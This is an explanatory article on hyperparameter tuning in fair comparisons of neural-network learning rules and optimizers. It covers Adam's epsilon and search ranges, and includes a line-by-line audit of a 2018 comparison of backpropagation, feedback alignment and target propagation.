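# Hyperparameter tuning and the fair comparison of learning algorithms

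## Hyperparameters, trials and tuning budgets

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A person has to choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include the size of each adjustment, the number of examples the network processes at a time, and the length of training. Hyperparameter tuning is the search for good values for these settings. It matters in any comparison of two learning algorithms because a better setting can easily improve accuracy more than a better algorithm can.

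### A training run

Training starts from random weights. The computer takes a small batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. It then works out which way each weight should move, moves it a little, and repeats the whole cycle thousands of times. In the simplest version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the move is one line:

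```
new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient
```

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight, and the learning rate scales each update to that weight. A run with a very small learning rate ends before the network has learned much, while a very large rate makes the updates overshoot and can make the loss increase sharply.

That cycle uses a learning rule and an optimizer. The learning rule turns errors into a direction of change for every weight. Backpropagation, the standard rule, computes the exact gradient by passing the error backward through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Feedback alignment instead passes the error back through fixed random weights, which yields a substitute for the gradient. The optimizer, such as SGD, Adam or Muon, turns the learning rule's output into steps. Since a researcher can pair either rule with any of these optimizers,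 a full description of an experiment comparing feedback alignment with backpropagation must include which optimizer each rule had, and with what settings.

### Adam's update

Adam appears in most of the comparisons relevant here, often as the baseline, the established method that a new one has to beat. Kingma and Ba (2014) designed it to give every weight its own step size. Here θ is a weight, g is its gradient, t is the step number and α is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages, m and v, which both start at zero.

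```
mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ        average of the gradient
vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²       average of the squared gradient
m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ)               bias correction
v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)               bias correction
θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)      the step
```

Kingma and Ba suggested α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸ for Adam, and many people have never changed the last three.

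The moment coefficients, β₁ and β₂, set how slowly old gradients fade from Adam's running averages. An average with coefficient β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so at the suggested values Adam bases its direction on about the last 10 gradients and its estimate of typical gradient size on about the last 1,000. Raising β₁ smooths the direction but makes the optimizer slower to change course. Raising β₂ steadies the step size but makes a burst of large gradients affect it for longer.

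Bias correction scales up both averages at the start of the run, when they are still too close to zero. On the first step, m is 0.1g and v is 0.001g². Dividing by 1 − 0.9 and 1 − 0.999 restores g and g², so the weight moves by the learning rate, 0.001, whatever the gradient's size. Without the correction, the first step would be about 3.2 times as long (0.1/√0.001).

Later steps behave much the same way. If the gradients for a weight keep pointing in one direction, the ratio of m̂ to √v̂ stays near 1 and the weight moves by about α each time. If they keep flipping sign, they cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, and the steps shrink. Adam's learning rate therefore roughly caps how far a weight can move in one step, whereas SGD's multiplies the gradient. A learning rule whose signals are all ten times smaller than the true gradient needs a learning rate ten times larger under SGD but hardly any change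 under Adam, where the factor of ten cancels. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, warns that good learning rates for Adam and for SGD with Nesterov momentum (which keeps part of the previous step going) typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

Epsilon keeps the denominator in Adam's update away from zero. At 10⁻⁸ it rarely has a noticeable effect, but very large values make Adam behave like a different optimizer.

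### Configurations, trials and searches

A configuration is one full assignment of values to the hyperparameters, and a trial is one training run of one configuration. The search space consists of the hyperparameters that vary, their ranges, and the distribution their values come from. The tuning budget is the total resources used to find a configuration, measured in trials, training steps, compute or time.

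No formula gives the best configuration in advance. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes the usual approach, which is to pick a set of configurations, train with each and keep the one that scores best. The remaining question is how to pick the set.

Grid search takes a short list of values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that the grid in the original Adam experiments had two values of β₁, three of β₂ and five learning rates, which makes 30 configurations. A fourth hyperparameter with five values would have raised that to 150. Random search draws each configuration independently from the search space, and it has an advantage even with very few trials. If the learning rate matters a great deal and a second hyperparameter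 hardly matters, a three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine. Bergstra and Bengio found that only a few hyperparameters really mattered on most datasets, and that these differed from dataset to dataset, so nobody could have designed the right grid beforehand. In their tests, random search found neural networks as good as those from a pure grid search, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time. It did less well against experts' careful mix of manual and grid search over 32 hyperparameters, matching their results on four of seven datasets and beating them on one.

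Independent draws are also practical, because a crashed trial doesn't invalidate the others and anyone with leftover compute can add more. Newer tools offer quasi-random sequences, which spread the draws more evenly, and adaptive samplers, which use the finished trials to choose the next.

A search over learning rates should use a logarithmic scale, because the ratio between two rates matters more than the difference. With a range from 0.0001 to 0.1, uniform draws would land above 0.01 about 90% of the time and below 0.001 less than 1% of the time, leaving the low end almost unsearched. Drawing the logarithm uniformly gives each factor of ten a third of the trials. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) also searched over the logarithm of 1 − β for the moment coefficients. This makes sense because raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 extends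 the memory of past gradients from 10 steps to 100, while the same increase from 0.5 to 0.59 extends it only from 2 steps to about 2.4.

### Seeds and data splits

Two trials of the same configuration seldom end with the same score. The random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so a different seed gives a slightly different network. Running several seeds shows how much a configuration's score varies, but not whether the configuration was chosen well.

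Scores usually vary more across hyperparameter configurations than across random seeds. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained networks to control robots and play games from recorded data, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets. Configurations produced more variation than seeds in 92% of the 731 algorithm-dataset pairs they examined, and in 83% after they removed outlier configurations. Among the top quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Error bars from five seeds can therefore be badly misleading if they are computed before a decent hyperparameter search, though they are informative afterwards.

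The experimenter also divides the data into three sets. The training set is used to adjust the weights. The validation set, which is kept out of training, is used to compare configurations and choose one. The test set is used to score the final choice, ideally only once. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) followed this order in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, which compares Muon, a newer optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole, with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-100 collection, they set aside 5,000 for validation and trained on the rest in their main image experiment. They used the 10,000 official test images only after freezing every configuration and analysis rule.

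Choosing configurations by test score inflates the result, since the winner is chosen partly because it happens to suit those particular examples. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured this inflation using 36,000 trained models and 30 trials per search. The gain was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and as much as 2.8 points on RTE, a small language task. When they tuned all eight models on the test set, the ranking did not change on three of five benchmarks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. When they tuned only one model on the test set and its rivals on validation data, 18 of 40 models overtook at least one rival. Rankings were distorted mostly because models were tuned unequally, a pattern that recurs with tuning in general.

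### What a reported accuracy measures

When a paper reports that method A reached 92% accuracy, that figure reflects both A and the search that found the configuration, because A has a separate accuracy for every configuration and seed. For each reported number, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 50 or 100 trials per optimizer, each a fifth of the full training length, and then trains the winning configuration again at full length with three seeds. If the search ranges or the number of trials changed, a different configuration might win and give a different score.

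Here are some invented accuracies, in percent, for two methods at three learning rates.

| | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 92 | 85 | 92 |
| Method B | 80 | 91 | 94 | 94 |
| Winner | A by 10 | A by 1 | B by 9 | B by 2 |

Method A wins when both methods use a learning rate of 0.01, which looks fair, but B wins by a wide margin when both use 0.1. When each method uses its own best learning rate, B wins by 2 points. Even this result depends on the range searched, because if the search had stopped at 0.01, A would have won with each method at its best rate in that range.

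The arithmetic behind this is simple. Call the distance between a method's best attainable score and its reported score its shortfall. Then

```
reported gap = (best A − best B) − (shortfall of A − shortfall of B)
```

At a learning rate of 0.01, the reported gap between A and B is 92 − 91 = 1. The true difference is 92 − 94 = −2. The shortfalls are 0 for A and 3 for B, so the reported gap equals −2 − (0 − 3) = 1. Readers of a paper see only the reported gap unless the paper describes the search. Real scores also vary with the random seed, which this toy example leaves out.

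Choi and colleagues showed that the results of a published comparison depended on which hyperparameters were tuned. They reran an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 in which the experimenters had tuned only the initial learning rate, and also found that Adam and its relative RMSProp had worse test error than plain SGD or SGD with momentum. When they tuned momentum and epsilon as well, keeping the update formulas the same, all four optimizers finished with nearly identical error. They concluded that Adam with epsilon left at its default and Adam with epsilon tuned should count as two different optimizers. Teja S and colleagues went further and included the distribution from which the hyperparameters are drawn in the optimizer's definition. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of a competition between training algorithms, considers an algorithm ready for comparison only when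 its inventors supply default values, a search space, or both.

### Three questions

"Which method is better?" can mean at least three things, and the toy table does not give them all the same answer.

When the methods are fully tuned, so that further search no longer helps, B is best, by 94 to 92. This comparison suits someone who wants to know what a learning rule can achieve, or who will reuse one configuration many times. Kingma and Ba made this kind of comparison in their experiments, searching a dense grid and reporting the best setting.

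Someone with little compute will ask instead which method is best for a given amount of tuning. With one trial at a randomly chosen learning rate, A averages 89.0 and B 88.3. With two trials at different learning rates, the better score averages 91.3 for A and 93.0 for B. Method A is therefore the better choice for one trial, and B for two or more. A tuning curve, which plots the expected best score against the number of trials, shows where the two methods cross.

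Methods can also be compared at their default settings, without any search. If both inventors recommend 0.01, A wins by one point, but B would win by two if its inventor had recommended 0.1. Defaults come from someone's earlier tuning, so comparing methods at their defaults partly measures how well that tuning went.

The rankings of real optimizers change just as readily depending on which of these questions is asked. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, drew 100 configurations for each of four optimizers and tried them on nine workloads, each a fixed combination of model, dataset and performance measure. The optimizers were Muon, NAdamW (a close variant of AdamW), AdEMAMix (which adds a slower running average of the gradient) and DiLoCo (which wraps an outer momentum step around an inner loop of AdamW). The score is the time limit divided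 by the time needed to reach a target, averaged over the workloads, so a score of 2 means reaching the target in half the allowed time. For runs that didn't reach the target, they extrapolated the time needed.

| Optimizer | Best configuration for each workload | One configuration for all nine | Configurations scoring 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.973 | 0.927 | 71% |
| NAdamW | 1.509 | 0.989 | 70% |
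| AdEMAMix | 1.403 | 0.583 | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 1.279 | 0.786 | 1% |

Muon wins by a wide margin when each workload is tuned separately, but NAdamW narrowly wins when one configuration has to be used for all workloads. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because almost any configuration of it works tolerably, though it comes last when fully tuned.

The middle column shows how good a default could be for these nine workloads, because Kasimbeg and colleagues picked each shared configuration as the best of 100 on those same workloads. The defaults people ship may be worse. In a separate test, they compared submitted algorithms, each with one configuration fixed in advance. The same Muon code scored 0.314 on the benchmark with one set of hyperparameters and 0.423 with another.

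Effort can also be measured in more than one unit. Akhtar and colleagues gave Muon and AdamW 23 candidate configurations each. Muon reached the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs when both optimizers processed the same amount of data. Given equal training time, Muon still had the lower average validation loss on both image tasks, but AdamW had the lower loss on both language models because the Muon implementation they used spent more than half its time on the optimizer step. The models were small and the code was unoptimized, so the timing result may well not carry over to large systems. With a single randomly chosen candidate, Muon was on average 13.7% worse than with the best in its pool, and AdamW was 7.5% worse; with ten candidates, both were within 1%.

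## A published comparison of learning rules, checked line by line

Backpropagation has a well-known weakness as a theory of how brains learn: its backward pass reuses the forward weights, and neurons have no known way to copy the strengths of their connections onto a separate return path. Several researchers have proposed learning rules that don't need the copy. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues, 2018) compares two families of these rules, feedback alignment and target propagation, with backpropagation on three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Backpropagation had the lowest error on all three, by a very small margin on MNIST and by more than 20 percentage points on ImageNet.

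The paper is a good one to audit because its appendix lists both the ranges searched and the winning configurations, so a reader can compare them.

### How the rules work

Backpropagation and feedback alignment differ in one matrix. Here e is the error signal at a layer, W is the matrix of forward weights, and B is a fixed random matrix. The slope is the derivative of the layer's activation function, and ⊙ means multiplying element by element.

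```
backpropagation              eₗ = (Wₗ₊₁ᵀ eₗ₊₁) ⊙ slopeₗ
feedback alignment           eₗ = (Bₗ₊₁ eₗ₊₁) ⊙ slopeₗ
direct feedback alignment    eₗ = (Bₗ e_output) ⊙ slopeₗ
```

During training, the forward weights come to align roughly with the random feedback weights B, so the substitute gradient starts to point in a direction that reduces the error. The direct version sends the output error straight to each layer instead of passing it back layer by layer.

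Target propagation sends a target back to each layer instead of an error. The target is the activity the layer should have had. A second set of weights learns to reconstruct each layer's input from its output. Passing the desired output backward through these learned inverses gives every layer its target, and each layer adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to that target.

The inverses are never perfect, so difference target propagation (DTP) corrects for their error. With h for a layer's actual activity and g for the learned inverse,

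```
targetₗ = hₗ + g(targetₗ₊₁) − g(hₗ₊₁)
```

Suppose a unit's activity is 2.0, and the inverse reconstructs it as 1.7 from the next layer's actual activity and as 1.9 from the next layer's target. Plain target propagation would set the unit's target at 1.9, which would lower its activity. But the reconstruction from the target is 0.2 higher than the one from the actual activity, so the unit's activity should rise. DTP adds this difference to 2.0 and sets the target at 2.2.

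DTP as first published used an ordinary gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer. Bartunov and colleagues removed that gradient in a variant called simplified DTP (SDTP), which instead passes the correct label back through the inverse. The label carries little information, since ten classes give only ten possible label vectors from which to reconstruct a whole layer's activity. Their other variant, AO-SDTP, adds random features of the last hidden layer to the output to give the inverse more information. They trained each form of target propagation on two schedules. The "parallel" schedule trains the forward weights and the inverses together, and the "alternating" schedule switches between them after every epoch (one pass through the training data).

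### The design and the results

Bartunov and colleagues first searched by hand for network architectures that suited DTP. They used a tanh activation function because earlier work had found it better for DTP than the more common ReLU, and they avoided pooling layers, which worked poorly with target propagation. They then used the same architectures for the other rules and ran a separate random search of 60 configurations for each method, always with the Adam optimizer. The score was the best error within 500 epochs.

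Some of the networks were fully connected, and others were locally connected. In a locally connected network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but every patch has its own weights. Convolutional networks share weights between patches, which the brain probably can't do.

These are the test errors, in percent. For ImageNet they are top-1 errors, the share of images for which the network's first guess was wrong.

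| Learning rule | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, locally connected | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, locally connected | ImageNet, locally connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.48 | 1.17 | 41.32 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.85 | 1.26 | 41.97 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 2.75 | 2.05 | 47.80 | 44.41 | – |
| DTP, alternating | 1.83 | 1.46 | 42.32 | 39.47 | 99.36 |
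| DTP, parallel | 2.86 | 1.52 | 59.14 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| SDTP, alternating | 2.28 | 1.90 | 54.27 | 45.66 | – |
| SDTP, parallel | 3.52 | 1.98 | 55.32 | 46.63 | 99.28 |
| AO-SDTP, alternating | 1.86 | 1.91 | 45.40 | 40.21 | – |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%, so the best form of target propagation had learned very little on ImageNet. Direct feedback alignment has no ImageNet score because its feedback matrices didn't fit on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The backpropagation error of 71.43% comes from the final paper; an earlier version had 71.79%. With a convolutional network, backpropagation had an error of 63.93%.

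In the table, the two DTP schedules have the same CIFAR-10 error, 39.47%, on the locally connected network, although their winning configurations and training errors differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying mistake, and nothing in the paper shows which.

### The same 60 trials for three settings and for eight

The appendix gives these search ranges.

| Hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0003 |
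| β₁ | fixed at 0.9 |
| β₂ | 0.99 or 0.999 |
| Epsilon | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸ |
| The same four for the inverse weights | the same ranges |
| Step size for the last hidden layer's target (DTP only) | 0.01 to 0.2 |
| Noise added when training the inverses | 0.01 to 0.3 |

The search varied three settings for backpropagation: the learning rate, β₂ and epsilon. DTP had eight, because it also needs the step size, the noise and three settings for a second Adam optimizer for its inverses. SDTP had seven. Every method got 60 trials, so the search covered DTP's space far more thinly than backpropagation's. Any resulting shortfall in tuning would make target propagation look worse than it is.

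The appendix gives the endpoints of the learning-rate range but not the distribution used to sample from it. The distribution matters because several of the winning CIFAR-10 configurations had learning rates below 0.00002. About 3% of uniform draws would fall below that value, compared with about 20% of logarithmic draws.

### Winning values from outside the search space

The winning configurations ought to lie inside the ranges. On MNIST, many of them don't.

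| Method and MNIST network | Setting | Winning value | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTP parallel, fully connected | Learning rate | 0.000757 | at most 0.0003 |
| | β₁ | 0.99 | fixed at 0.9 |
| | β₂ | 0.95 | 0.99 or 0.999 |
| | Epsilon | 10⁻³ | at most 10⁻⁴ |
| | Noise | 0.361 | at most 0.3 |
| SDTP alternating, fully connected | Inverse learning rate | 0.009572 | at most 0.0003 |
| DTP alternating, locally connected | Target step size | 0.311 | at most 0.2 |
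| Direct feedback alignment, locally connected | Learning rate | 0.002462 | at most 0.0003 |

The inverse learning rate for SDTP is about 32 times the stated maximum, so rounding can't explain it. All ten winning MNIST configurations listed for DTP, SDTP and direct feedback alignment have at least one value out of range, while all five listed for backpropagation and feedback alignment have every value within range. On CIFAR-10, both winning DTP configurations for the locally connected network also have at least one value out of range. The appendix lists no winning configurations for AO-SDTP.

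The most likely explanation is that some of the searches used wider ranges than the appendix lists. If every rule had the wider ranges on MNIST, the comparison there was fair and the published table of ranges is wrong. If only target propagation and direct feedback alignment had them, those rules still did worse than backpropagation despite a wider search. Backpropagation's lead on MNIST holds in both cases, but anyone repeating the DTP search with the published ranges could not find the configuration that the original search selected.

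The out-of-range values also raise a doubt about ImageNet, where every winning value lies inside the ranges. Parallel DTP did best with an inverse learning rate of 0.000852 on the locally connected CIFAR-10 network and 0.000234 on ImageNet. If the ceiling of 0.0003 really applied on ImageNet, the search could not have tried values near 0.000852, which had worked best on the most similar smaller network.

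At the other end of the range, the two DTP winners on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network had forward learning rates of 0.000012 and 0.000013, just above the minimum of 0.00001. A lower rate might have done better. One of these two runs is the parallel DTP result of 59.14%, the worst in its column. Backpropagation's winner, at 0.000019, was also fairly close to the minimum, so a lower minimum might have helped backpropagation too.

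### One test set and one run

Bartunov and colleagues don't mention a validation split. They reported the best error over 500 epochs, and their histograms show the best test accuracy of each configuration, so they apparently used the test set to choose both the configuration and the stopping epoch. This inflates every score, but they treated all the rules the same way, and Fregonara and colleagues found gains of less than 0.2 points from choosing the configuration this way on CIFAR-10. Choosing the best epoch inflates the scores further.

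The lack of repeated runs is more serious for the close results, which a different random seed could reverse. In the peer reviews that the conference published with the paper (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer asked how many random initialisations each number was based on. The final paper does not report this. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have 10,000 test images, so backpropagation's lead over feedback alignment is 9 images on the locally connected MNIST network and 65 on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network. Sampling error alone is about 15 images in the first case and 70 in the second, assuming the two methods make independent mistakes.

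Two of the reviewers also noticed that some test errors were still falling when training stopped. One pointed to all the DTP variants on the locally connected CIFAR-10 network and wondered whether the alternatives would have done significantly better if the number of epochs had also been a hyperparameter. After reading the response to the reviews, this reviewer accepted a fixed number of epochs as a perfectly good measure for machine learning but still thought it suboptimal for comparing biologically plausible rules. Part of DTP's deficit in the 500-epoch CIFAR-10 scores may therefore be due to slow learning rather than a worse final result.

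### ImageNet after epoch 10

Finishing 60 ImageNet runs would have taken too much compute, so Bartunov and colleagues started 60 configurations, compared them after 10 epochs and continued only the best one. This favours configurations that learn quickly at first. It also means that each ImageNet score comes from a single completed run.

This was most likely to hurt the rules with the most settings to tune. Alternating DTP did as well as parallel DTP or better on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet its error was 99.36%, against 98.34% for parallel. Because each schedule had only one surviving run and both results were close to chance, this reversal is almost no evidence about which schedule is better.

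Bartunov and colleagues wrote that it would be premature to conclude that target propagation cannot do well on ImageNet. They suggested that deeper networks might need finer tuning, such as a separate learning rate or noise level for each layer, and that years of work on architectures and initialisation had been done with backpropagation in mind. They concluded only that these rules don't work on ImageNet out of the box.

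### Which conclusions hold up

A flaw in a comparison does most damage when it favours the winner. The choice of architecture favoured target propagation, and backpropagation still won. The epoch-10 cut and the thin search favoured backpropagation, but to overturn the result they would have to account for its 21.65-point lead over feedback alignment on ImageNet. Because feedback alignment has no inverses to train, it also had the same Adam settings to search as backpropagation. The conclusion that backpropagation was far better than feedback alignment on the ImageNet network is therefore solid. So is its lead on the locally connected CIFAR-10 network, where feedback alignment was 5 points behind after a full search.

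The drop in accuracy from removing the last gradient from DTP also looks real. SDTP was 12 points worse than DTP on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network under the alternating schedule, even though it had one fewer setting to tune. AO-SDTP recovered about 9 of those points, as we would expect if SDTP's targets carry too little information.

Other claims are weaker. The small leads over feedback alignment on MNIST and on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network show that the two rules were close, but not which was better. Feedback alignment beat every form of target propagation on ImageNet, even on an architecture designed for its rival, but the true size of the gap is unknown because of DTP's eight settings and the early cut. Bartunov and colleagues called the numbers for direct feedback alignment a rough approximation, because the rule was sensitive to architecture and they had chosen the architectures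 for another rule. Direct feedback alignment seemed to perform especially poorly with the narrow 256-unit layers of the fully connected MNIST network.

The paper's histograms show the accuracy of all the configurations on MNIST and CIFAR-10, not just the best ones. Unlike the table of errors, they show that backpropagation was the most stable rule and target propagation was the most sensitive to its hyperparameters. Some of that sensitivity comes from having eight hyperparameters to set instead of three. But practitioners have to set all eight, so the finding still matters to those with a small tuning budget.

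The reviews seem to have improved the paper's reporting. The reviewer who asked about initialisations also asked for the best hyperparameters and the missing ImageNet result for alternating DTP, and the final paper includes both. Without the list of best values, readers could not have noticed that they came from outside the ranges.

### Feedback alignment with a different optimizer

Bartunov and colleagues used Adam throughout, which turns out to have favored feedback alignment. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with both SGD and Adam. They reported a large gap between the two optimizers, especially for feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment, even after tuning the learning rates. They also tested rules that send errors back using only the signs of the forward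 weights. The table gives the test errors, in percent, for a 5-layer and a 56-layer network.

| Learning rule | 5 layers, SGD | 5 layers, Adam | 56 layers, SGD | 56 layers, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 14.23 | 15.92 | 8.30 | 7.83 |
| Feedback alignment | 46.69 | 40.67 | 34.88 | 29.23 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 54.21 | 37.59 | 38.01 | 32.02 |
| Signs only | 16.22 | 16.34 | 8.20 | 9.19 |

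On the small network, switching from SGD to Adam cut direct feedback alignment's error by almost 17 points and raised backpropagation's by less than 2. A researcher who used SGD for both rules to be fair would have found a 40-point gap in error, compared with 23 points when each rule uses its better optimizer.

That is still much more than the 5 points Bartunov and colleagues found between backpropagation and ordinary feedback alignment on their locally connected network. The architectures probably explain most of the difference. Backpropagation gains much more than feedback alignment does from modern convolutional designs, which people developed for backpropagation. The near-tie on CIFAR-10 in 2018 came from a fully connected network on which backpropagation got 41% of the images wrong.

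The signs-only results also limit the 2018 conclusion. This rule stays within about 2 points of backpropagation in every column, so exact copies of the weights are evidently not essential, although the rule still requires each weight's sign. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout also cited work in which feedback methods with better-aligned weights came close to backpropagation on ImageNet. The rules Bartunov and colleagues tested in 2018 failed on ImageNet, but that failure does not extend to every rule that avoids exact weight copying.

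### Forward-only rules with separately tuned baselines

More recent work has dropped the backward pass through the network altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 2018 comparison, proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022. In it, each layer learns on its own to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. Mono-Forward gives each hidden layer a small matrix that turns its activity into class scores, and trains the layer on those scores alone.

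Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, compared these rules with backpropagation under a stricter protocol than the 2018 one. Each rule trained the type of network its inventors had used, and backpropagation trained an identical network. Spyra tuned each rule and its backpropagation baseline separately, typically with 30 to 50 trials, chose configurations by validation accuracy, and stopped each run when its validation score no longer improved. The tuning still differed in one way, since the search sometimes cut weak trials short for backpropagation but generally not for the alternatives.

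Spyra found that Mono-Forward was more accurate than backpropagation on fully connected networks and used up to 41% less energy. Spyra and Dzwinel (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, at first reported the same advantage from three runs per method. On CIFAR-10, Mono-Forward reached 62.34% accuracy and backpropagation reached 61.13%.

A later version of the paper uses almost 1,000 runs, with 50 tuning trials for each of the two rules and 20 paired seeds on the CIFAR tasks. Mono-Forward's accuracy advantage grew, but its energy advantage reversed. When each rule trained until it stopped improving, Mono-Forward reached 66.37% on CIFAR-10, against 62.47% for backpropagation, and led by 5.04 points on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. It used 3.2 to 4.0 times as much energy because it made about four times as many passes through the data. When both rules made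 the same number of passes, Mono-Forward used 12.5% to 19.9% less energy on the CIFAR networks. Its accuracy matched backpropagation's on CIFAR-100 and was 1.11 points lower on CIFAR-10.

Which rule was more efficient therefore depended on when training stopped. The NIPS reviewers had raised this objection to the fixed 500 epochs. The larger sample also changed the result for Forward-Forward. In Spyra's three runs, it was 0.75 points ahead of backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. In the rewritten study, which used seven seeds, it trailed backpropagation in all four of its tests, by 0.01 to 1.10 points.

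Spyra and Dzwinel's accuracy result is good evidence that a rule without a global backward pass can beat a tuned backpropagation baseline on the same network. The result covers only fully connected networks, which are poor at recognising images. Their small convolutional network reached 85.6% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation, but they did not try Mono-Forward on a convolutional network. They also used slightly different optimizers, AdamW for backpropagation and Adam for Mono-Forward.

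Backpropagation still leads on convolutional networks. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, built a strong version of Forward-Forward and compared it with backpropagation on the same network, adding an extra output to each layer of the backpropagation version to match them more closely. Backpropagation scored 2.40 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.93 points higher on CIFAR-100, and a second seed gave nearly the same gaps. Chen used one training recipe for both rules, including a learning rate of 0.0002, instead of tuning each separately. Chen also disclosed that each score is the best test accuracy seen during training, which repeats the 2018 practice. More tuning of either rule could change the size of the gaps.

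Chen's version reached only 49.4% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but another group's method, published at about the same time, reached 73.01% on that subset with a different network. Chen also cited a Forward-Forward method with 51.58% accuracy on the full 1,000 classes. Its error of 48.42% is lower than the 71.43% of the 2018 backpropagation baseline, but the Forward-Forward method used a newer, very wide convolutional network, so the comparison doesn't establish which learning rule is better. The result does show that training each layer locally can work on ImageNet.

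## Choosing which hyperparameters to search, and over what ranges

A search can only return a configuration inside its search space. Two researchers can therefore compare the same optimizers on the same network, with the same number of trials, and publish opposite rankings because they searched different ranges. Optimizer researchers had a long dispute of this kind over whether Adam and its relatives produce worse networks than plain SGD. Much of the dispute depended on epsilon, the Adam setting that people are least likely to change.

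### What epsilon does to Adam

Take two weights whose gradients hold steady at 0.01 and 0.0001. For a steady gradient, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its size, so Adam's step is

```
step = α × g / (|g| + ε)
```

| ε | Step for g = 0.01 | Step for g = 0.0001 | Ratio of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.0000 α | 0.9999 α | 1.0 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.909 α | 0.0909 α | 10 |
| 1 | 0.0099 α | 0.0001 α | 99 |

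If one weight's gradient is a hundred times another's, and both are far above 10⁻⁸ but far below 1, Adam with its usual ε of 10⁻⁸ gives the two weights nearly equal steps. At ε = 1, the steps differ about a hundredfold, as they would under SGD with momentum, where the step is proportional to the gradient. Epsilon therefore controls how much Adam evens out the steps, and a large enough value removes this effect.

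Raising epsilon also shrinks every step. With α = 0.001, going from ε = 10⁻⁸ to ε = 1 cuts the larger step from 0.001 to about 0.00001. Someone who raises epsilon without also raising the learning rate will see the network barely train, and may wrongly conclude that large values of epsilon are bad.

Whether a value of Adam's epsilon is large depends on the size of the gradients. Dividing every gradient by ten changes Adam's step exactly as multiplying epsilon by ten would. This matters when comparing learning rules because feedback alignment's error signals may differ in size from backpropagation's, and Adam cancels that difference only while epsilon is small relative to both. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the top of the range in the 2018 comparison of learning rules, a steady gradient of 0.01 produces 99% of the full step, but one of 0.0001 produces only half.

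### When one optimizer contains another

Choi and colleagues generalized this observation about epsilon into a definition. Optimizer N includes optimizer M if, for every configuration of M, some sequence of configurations of N produces updates arbitrarily close to M's, whatever gradients came before. In the simplest chain of inclusions, momentum includes SGD and Adam includes momentum.

```
SGD         θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ
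momentum    uₜ = γ uₜ₋₁ + gₜ        θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η uₜ
Adam        θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)
```

Momentum with γ = 0 is exactly SGD. Adam reaches momentum only in a limit. Once ε dwarfs √v̂, Adam's step is close to (α/ε) m̂. If β₁ = γ, then m̂ is (1 − β₁) times momentum's u, apart from the bias correction. The two optimizers therefore take almost the same steps when

```
α = η ε / (1 − β₁)
```

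The bias correction still distorts the early steps, but the definition allows learning-rate schedules, which can undo the distortion. To imitate momentum with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, Adam with ε = 1,000 needs a learning rate of 1,000, a million times the value Kingma and Ba suggested.

A fully tuned optimizer cannot do worse than one it includes. Suppose momentum's best configuration ends with an error of 8%. Configurations of Adam with a large enough epsilon can match momentum's steps as closely as we like. If tiny changes in the steps make only tiny changes in the result, Adam's error over a run of fixed length can also come as close to 8% as we like, so its best error is 8% or lower. If an experiment shows tuned Adam doing worse than momentum by more than noise, the search missed a region of Adam's hyperparameter space that contains better configurations.

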